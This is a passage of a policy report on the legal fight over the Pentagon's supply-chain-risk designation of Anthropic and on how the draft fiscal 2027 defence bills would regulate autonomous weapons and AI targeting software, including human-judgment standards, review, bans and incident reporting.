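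The government argued that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused its terms in silence. The court did not believe this, partly because the restrictions had been in place for two years while officials praised the company and gave it security clearances. The government's case was not helped by events in April, when officials were discussing work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to deploy it. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

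The company did worse in Washington, where the appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces part of the order. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial interference in how the Department obtains AI during a war.

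At the hearing on 19 May, two of the three judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI might be reason enough for the exclusion. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao as saying, "This is a fundamental black box." On 25 September, the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one, with Rao and Judge Katsas in the majority. Bot Mutiny quotes their finding that the Department had "ample support" for concluding that Claude presented a national security risk.

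Both rulings can stand for now because they concern different statutes. The California judgment removes the government-wide ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation under section 3252. The Washington judgment leaves in place the designation under the 2018 act, which is enough to keep Claude out of the Department's systems.

The two rulings are much harder to reconcile on the Constitution. The California court found retaliation for speech, while the Washington majority found that Hegseth had broken no constitutional limit. Anthropic relies on this conflict in asking the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without any sign of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also says that Hegseth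 skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. No decision on the request was public by early December.

### What this means for a supplier that enforces its contract

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. CCIA supported Anthropic in court, so it is not neutral, but its concern is sound. If a supplier can be a risk without intending harm, officials could also label as a risk a supplier that suspends service because it believes the Department has broken the contract. The Department could also argue that a suspension is worse than anything Anthropic did, since Anthropic never stopped a model from working.

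A clause promising that the Department will never designate the supplier would probably be worthless, because no contract can take away a power that Congress has given the Secretary. But a contract can make a designation harder to justify. Section 3252 requires the Secretary to find that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available", and the California court found nothing in the record showing which measures the Department had considered before it excluded Anthropic. If the contract already contains a 15-day dispute procedure and a way to disconnect a single weapon, the Department would have to explain why it did not use them.

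The supplier should use that procedure before it speaks to the press. Public criticism may be protected speech, as the California court held, but its final judgment came six months after Hegseth's announcement, and Anthropic is still excluded.

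## Writing the limit into statute

A supplier that insists on a limit risks losing its Pentagon business, as Anthropic did. If Congress set the limit, suppliers would not have to insist on one. Congress had not passed such a limit by early December 2026, but *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the U.S. Senate's draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027, has a long section on autonomous weapons.

### What a statute can and cannot do

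A statute can cover all the models and software the Department uses, while a supplier's contract binds the Department only when it uses that supplier's model. If OpenAI's contract forbids a use, a commander can turn to another company's model, or to specialised software that no AI contract mentions.

The Department can rewrite Directive 3000.09 by itself, but only Congress can amend a statute. A statute can also require the Department to report to Congress, whereas a supplier can obtain reports only for itself.

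A new statute would affect existing contracts. An any-lawful-use clause permits only lawful uses, so if Congress banned a use, every contract with that clause would stop permitting it, and nobody would need to renegotiate.

The Senate bill is weak on enforcement. It does not give suppliers a right to sue, and courts seldom infer one from a law that only tells officials what to do. The general law on challenging federal agencies also excludes military authority exercised in the field in wartime. A supplier could still argue that an unlawful use broke its contract, but it would have only the contract's remedies.

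Congress's own enforcement tools are hearings and control over funding. For example, another section of the same bill restricts the Air Force Secretary's travel funds until Congress gets a briefing on a laboratory project. The section on autonomous weapons has no such penalty for a late or empty report.

### Duties already in law

So far Congress has mostly asked for information about autonomous weapons:

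- The defence act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of a change to Directive 3000.09.
- The act for 2025 requires reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. It also declares a policy of keeping positive human action in the president's nuclear decisions.
- The act for 2026 requires notice within 30 days of any waiver under the directive. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, lists this among the act's most important AI provisions.

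The defence committees should therefore learn of a rewritten directive even if the Department never publishes it. The waiver notice is easier to avoid, because a new directive could abolish the senior review and leave the Department with no waiver to report. Congress could prevent this by putting the review into statute.

### Human judgment in the Senate bill

Section 1647 would add a new section to the US Code. The committee intends the new section to last only until the technology needs less direct oversight, but set no end date. According to the Arms Control Association, Section 1647 largely follows a bill from the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed and includes substantial parts of another by Senator Mark Kelly. The association also reports that the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

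The Senate bill goes further than the directive in one respect. The directive only requires that a weapon's design allow appropriate human judgment, while the bill also requires the Secretary to ensure that personnel "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" and consistently monitor deployed AI-enabled autonomous weapons.

It does not specify how much judgment is appropriate. Its two "levels of human judgment" for weapons are really levels of risk. Level 1 means little or no danger to life if the weapon fails, and Level 2 means moderate or high danger. The level determines how much of the testing regime applies, but not what a commander has to know or decide.

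The bill's other standard is "ultimate human responsibility", which comes from Kelly. A commander or operator must be able to exercise "informed human agency" in three ways:

- understand the weapon's operational context, with the help of training and design
- "supervise, intervene in, or terminate" its use of force, "when appropriate given system design"
- ensure that it complies with the law and the rules of engagement

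Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), which compares this year's Senate proposals, finds that Kelly's comes closest to defining meaningful human control. But the condition about system design weakens the second item considerably. If a drone is hunting for tanks in a valley where jamming has cut its radio link, nobody can supervise it or call it off. The Department could say that supervision is not appropriate for this drone because engineers designed it to work without a link.

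Another paragraph, read alone, would rule out the drone. It requires the Department to engineer these systems so that operators keep "a means for human intervention to disengage or deactivate" any that behave in unintended ways, with no exception based on a system's design. The Department would reply that the more detailed paragraph on supervision governs, and it would probably win, because that paragraph's words about design would otherwise have no effect. If Congress wants an off switch on every weapon, it should delete those words.

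### Who would approve a weapon

The Senate bill would put a review into law but change who is in charge of it, although news reports describe the bill as codifying the directive. Under the directive, three senior officials must each approve a weapon. Under the bill, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, or anyone else the Secretary designates, could verify it after consulting the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Under Secretary for Policy's approval would no longer be required, and the Secretary could designate an officer from the command that wants the weapon.

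Other changes are stricter than the directive. The first review would come before prototyping, which the directive allows without review. A verification would expire after three years. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would be responsible for testing covered systems whichever purchasing route the Department used. This would close the testing gap for fast-track programmes if the office had enough staff.

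### Which weapons and software the bill covers

The U.S. Senate bill copies the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, then adds an exclusion. A weapon does not count as autonomous "solely because" it uses autonomous terminal guidance to acquire and track "a target class" that an operator designated by the time of launch.

The 2023 directive does not accept a class of targets as an operator's selection. Under the bill, however, if the operator of the tank-hunting drone enters one model of tank before launch, the Department could argue that the drone is only using terminal guidance and so is not an autonomous weapon. The better reading is that terminal guidance means steering in the last part of an attack, which does not cover a half-hour search. The bill also has a separate exception for weapons whose target a person "individually designated", which would be unnecessary if naming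 a class were enough. But the bill does not define terminal guidance, and replacing "target class" with "individual target" would settle the matter.

The exception for individually designated targets is one of ten, most of them adapted from the directive. The exception for operator-supervised weapons that intercept fast or massed attacks is wider than the directive's version, because it does not require the weapons to defend a staffed base or crewed platform. The Golden Dome missile shield would probably qualify if an operator supervised it.

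For suppliers of language models, the most important change is that the section also applies to AI used in lethal targeting. It covers software that supports validating a target, deciding to engage it, acquiring it, or working out the parameters of the attack. A model in a data centre that ranks approved targets for an officer would need review, although the directive probably does not cover it. A model that searches intelligence reports for possible targets might not need review, because that search comes before validation.

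The exception for "systems that are not weapon systems" could undo this, because that phrase fits a model in a data centre. But the exceptions are listed as categories of autonomous weapons, so this one should not remove software that the section covers separately. Congress could avoid the argument by deleting the exception.

Under the wider coverage, a model that sends coordinates to an ordinary cruise missile without anyone approving them would also need review as targeting software.

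### Prohibited uses and the missing waiver

The bill bans three uses of autonomy or AI unless another statute allows them:

- the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon
- monitoring, tracking, profiling or targeting people in the United States, except in accordance with applicable law
- lethal force by an autonomous weapon "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment"

The nuclear ban is the clearest, though it may not stop a model from recommending a launch to a person who then decides. It also doesn't cover the use of AI for nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed banning. The surveillance ban, like OpenAI's original contract wording, mainly forbids what other law already forbids. It may not even apply to surveillance software, such as a program that tracks protesters, because a later paragraph limits the section's requirements to lethal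 autonomous weapons and lethal targeting software.

The third ban depends on the undefined standard. If senior officials decide that a commander's order to search the valley involves enough judgment, the tank-hunting drone is legal. The ban also covers only force "by autonomous weapon", so it would not apply to the model and the cruise missile.

Because the section contains no waiver, Just Security considers its bans stronger than those in Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill. But its closing rule provides that nothing in the section prevents "the rapid development and deployment" of AI-reliant military capabilities in a national security crisis, conflict or war. The Department could read this as permission to field a weapon in wartime before the review is complete. A waiver would need an official's signature, and under existing law Congress would be notified of a waiver of the directive, but the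 wartime rule requires neither step. Replacing the rule with an ordinary waiver that has a time limit and a duty to notify Congress would be safer.

### Records and incidents

Covered systems must keep records of target selection data, "decision logic" and what operators did, to allow later review of an attack. The duty applies only "to the maximum extent practicable". This qualifier matters for a drone that destroys itself and its memory when it hits the target, because radio jamming may have stopped it from sending its records first.

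A language model's "decision logic" is also hard to record. Engineers can save the input, the output and the model version, but the reasons a model gives may not reflect how it reached its answer. The bill does not set a retention period or require protection against tampering.

It would also create a central repository of incidents, modelled where practicable on aviation safety reporting. Units would report malfunctions, unexpected behaviour and cases where a system selected a target against the commander's intent, even if the target was never attacked. For example, they would report a drone that picked out a school bus before an operator stopped it. Near misses like this reveal faults before anyone dies, and investigators can still question the operator and examine the drone.

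Information in the repository would stay mostly inside the Department. Kelly's stand-alone bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), required a classified briefing to Congress on the repository at least twice a year. The defence bill drops that briefing and requires an annual report until 2037, but only on "the administration of this section", so the Secretary could describe the repository without disclosing its contents. Suppliers get no right to see incidents involving their own models.

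### The House bill and the separate Senate bills

The main provision on these weapons in the House version of the defence bill, H.R. 8800, instead orders the Department to update Directive 3000.09. The provision, from Representative Sara Jacobs, is section 1524 in the version Just Security examined. The update must cover subjects including human responsibility, audit trails, testing, training and human intervention.

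The House bill covers more than the Senate's. It includes semi-autonomous weapons and AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions on the use of force, so a model that finds possible targets would probably be covered. But the Department would write the actual limits and could later loosen them. The bill also includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

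| Proposal | Main rule | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly | The testing director must certify weapons able to attack without human supervision | Interceptors with human supervision in their design are protected |
| Coons and Reed | Review and testing according to the human judgment needed | The Secretary may exempt "safer and more reliable" weapons under continuous supervision, unless Congress objects |
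| Slotkin | No lethal force without appropriate human judgment | A waiver in "extraordinary circumstances" |
| Senate defence bill | Review, testing and three bans | Ten exceptions and the wartime rule |
| House defence bill | The Department must update its directive | The Department chooses the detailed limits |

Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act also covers semi-autonomous weapons, and requires a named commander to be accountable for each engagement or class of engagements. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs no further intervention by an operator. Kelly's definition differs only in adding "human" before "operator", which rules out any argument that a supervising program could be the operator.

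Slotkin's waiver has the most measurable condition, which is that the weapon's error rate must not exceed that of trained people doing similar work. Just Security reports that in early tests the Maven Smart System identified tanks correctly 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30 percent in snow. On those results, a weapon that relied on the software to choose its targets would not have met the condition.

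None of these proposals limits how many targets a person may approve in an hour. According to Just Security, the monitoring group Airwars counted 17,000 targets that the United States and Israel struck in Iran over 40 days, or 425 a day.

### "Select and engage" or "identify, select, or engage"

The directive, Kelly's bill and the Senate defence bill all define an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage" targets without further intervention. A drafter who wanted much wider coverage might write "identify, select, or engage", because "or" would include systems that do only one of these things.

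The operator of a loitering munition might pick out a truck on the munition's video feed, then release control for the final dive. The munition steers itself into the truck. In this case the operator selected the target, and the munition engaged it without further help.

| What the munition does alone | "Select and engage" | "Identify, select, or engage" |
|---|---|---|
| Steers through the final dive | Not autonomous | Autonomous |
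| Labels vehicles on the screen for the operator to choose from | Not autonomous | Autonomous |
| Chooses the truck and dives into it | Autonomous | Autonomous |

The wider wording would cover most homing missiles, including types that armed forces have used for decades. A ban based on it would be unworkable, and even a review requirement would make officials spend time on weapons that nobody is worried about.

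The narrow wording has the opposite fault. It misses a cloud model that selects a target for an ordinary missile to engage, because neither system does both. A drafter could combine "select or engage" with the Senate's exception for a target that a person individually designated, provided the weapon does not have to choose among possible targets. That would exempt the final dive onto the truck but cover the cloud model.

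### How the bill would change existing contracts

OpenAI's limit on weapons applies only where law, regulation or policy "requires human control", and no current rule clearly does. Section 1653 of the Senate bill might supply one. It would require regulations that keep force subject to a human chain of "command and control", and it describes the directive as requiring that everyone in that chain "may exercise control over such system". That description is inaccurate, because the directive's standard is judgment rather than control, but it would have legal weight of its own if enacted.

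OpenAI could then argue that the law requires human control of every AI-enabled weapon. The Department would answer that "command and control" is the ordinary military term for who gives orders to whom, but OpenAI would still have a better argument than it has today. However, the company has stated that its contract refers to the law as it stood at signing. If so, a later statute would not trigger the clause.

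Section 1652 of the bill would also stop the Department from signing or renewing AI contracts unless the supplier discloses details of its system, including its classifiers, filters and guardrail settings, and can send an update within 48 hours of being asked. That would make it harder for the Department to claim it was surprised when the system blocked a request.

### The arguments over the Senate text

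Statutes are slow to change, and this one would regulate a technology that changes every few months. Because verifications would be limited to three years, the Department would have to review about 20 systems a year indefinitely if it had 60 covered systems. It would also start with a backlog, because weapons that the old process approved or exempted would need a new review unless one of the ten exceptions applied. The bill sets no timetable for clearing that backlog.

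A related objection is that reviews would slow the United States down while China fields similar weapons. The bill's exceptions for missile defence and its wartime rule already go far to accommodate this concern. The Department has not published how long its own reviews take, so the likely delay is unknown. A deadline for officials to finish each review would address the concern more directly than a wartime exemption.

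Slotkin answers such complaints by saying the limits are modest. She called them "reasonable and not overly dictatorial" in remarks to NOTUS, quoted by Responsible Statecraft, and took their likely inclusion in the bill's base text as a sign of agreement between the parties. Rocco, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, praises the reviews, the privacy assessments and the incident repository. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Georgia, told Small Wars Journal (2026) that Congress was responding to fears of civilian deaths "without any clear human decision-maker in the chain".

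Critics who want a stricter law object that the standard is vague. One observer told Responsible Statecraft that Slotkin's bill requires "appropriate" judgment without clearly defining the word. The defence bill doesn't clearly define it either, and its new standard of ultimate human responsibility also depends on what is "appropriate given system design". Enacting a vague phrase would still help, because the Department could no longer delete it and Congress could ask officials to explain how they applied it.

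The Arms Control Association has a different complaint, that the committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons. The text supports this, since its opening sentence makes it the Department's policy to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities to the extent practicable", with appropriate human oversight. A supplier that asked for an exception like Anthropic's could expect the Department to quote that sentence. Congress could remove the sentence without weakening any of the safeguards.

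### Where the bill stood in December 2026

The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the bill on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026), and the Senate committee finished its own on 10 June. Party leaders from both chambers then negotiate a compromise, which usually reaches a final vote in December or January. The watchdog group POGO describes the bill as "almost done", but it had not become law by early December.

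The compromise could keep the Senate's section, the House's, parts of both or neither. Combining the House's broader coverage with the Senate's binding duties would put the strongest limits on the targeting software that AI suppliers sell. If the compromise keeps only the House provision, the limit will remain in a directive that the Department writes and can change.
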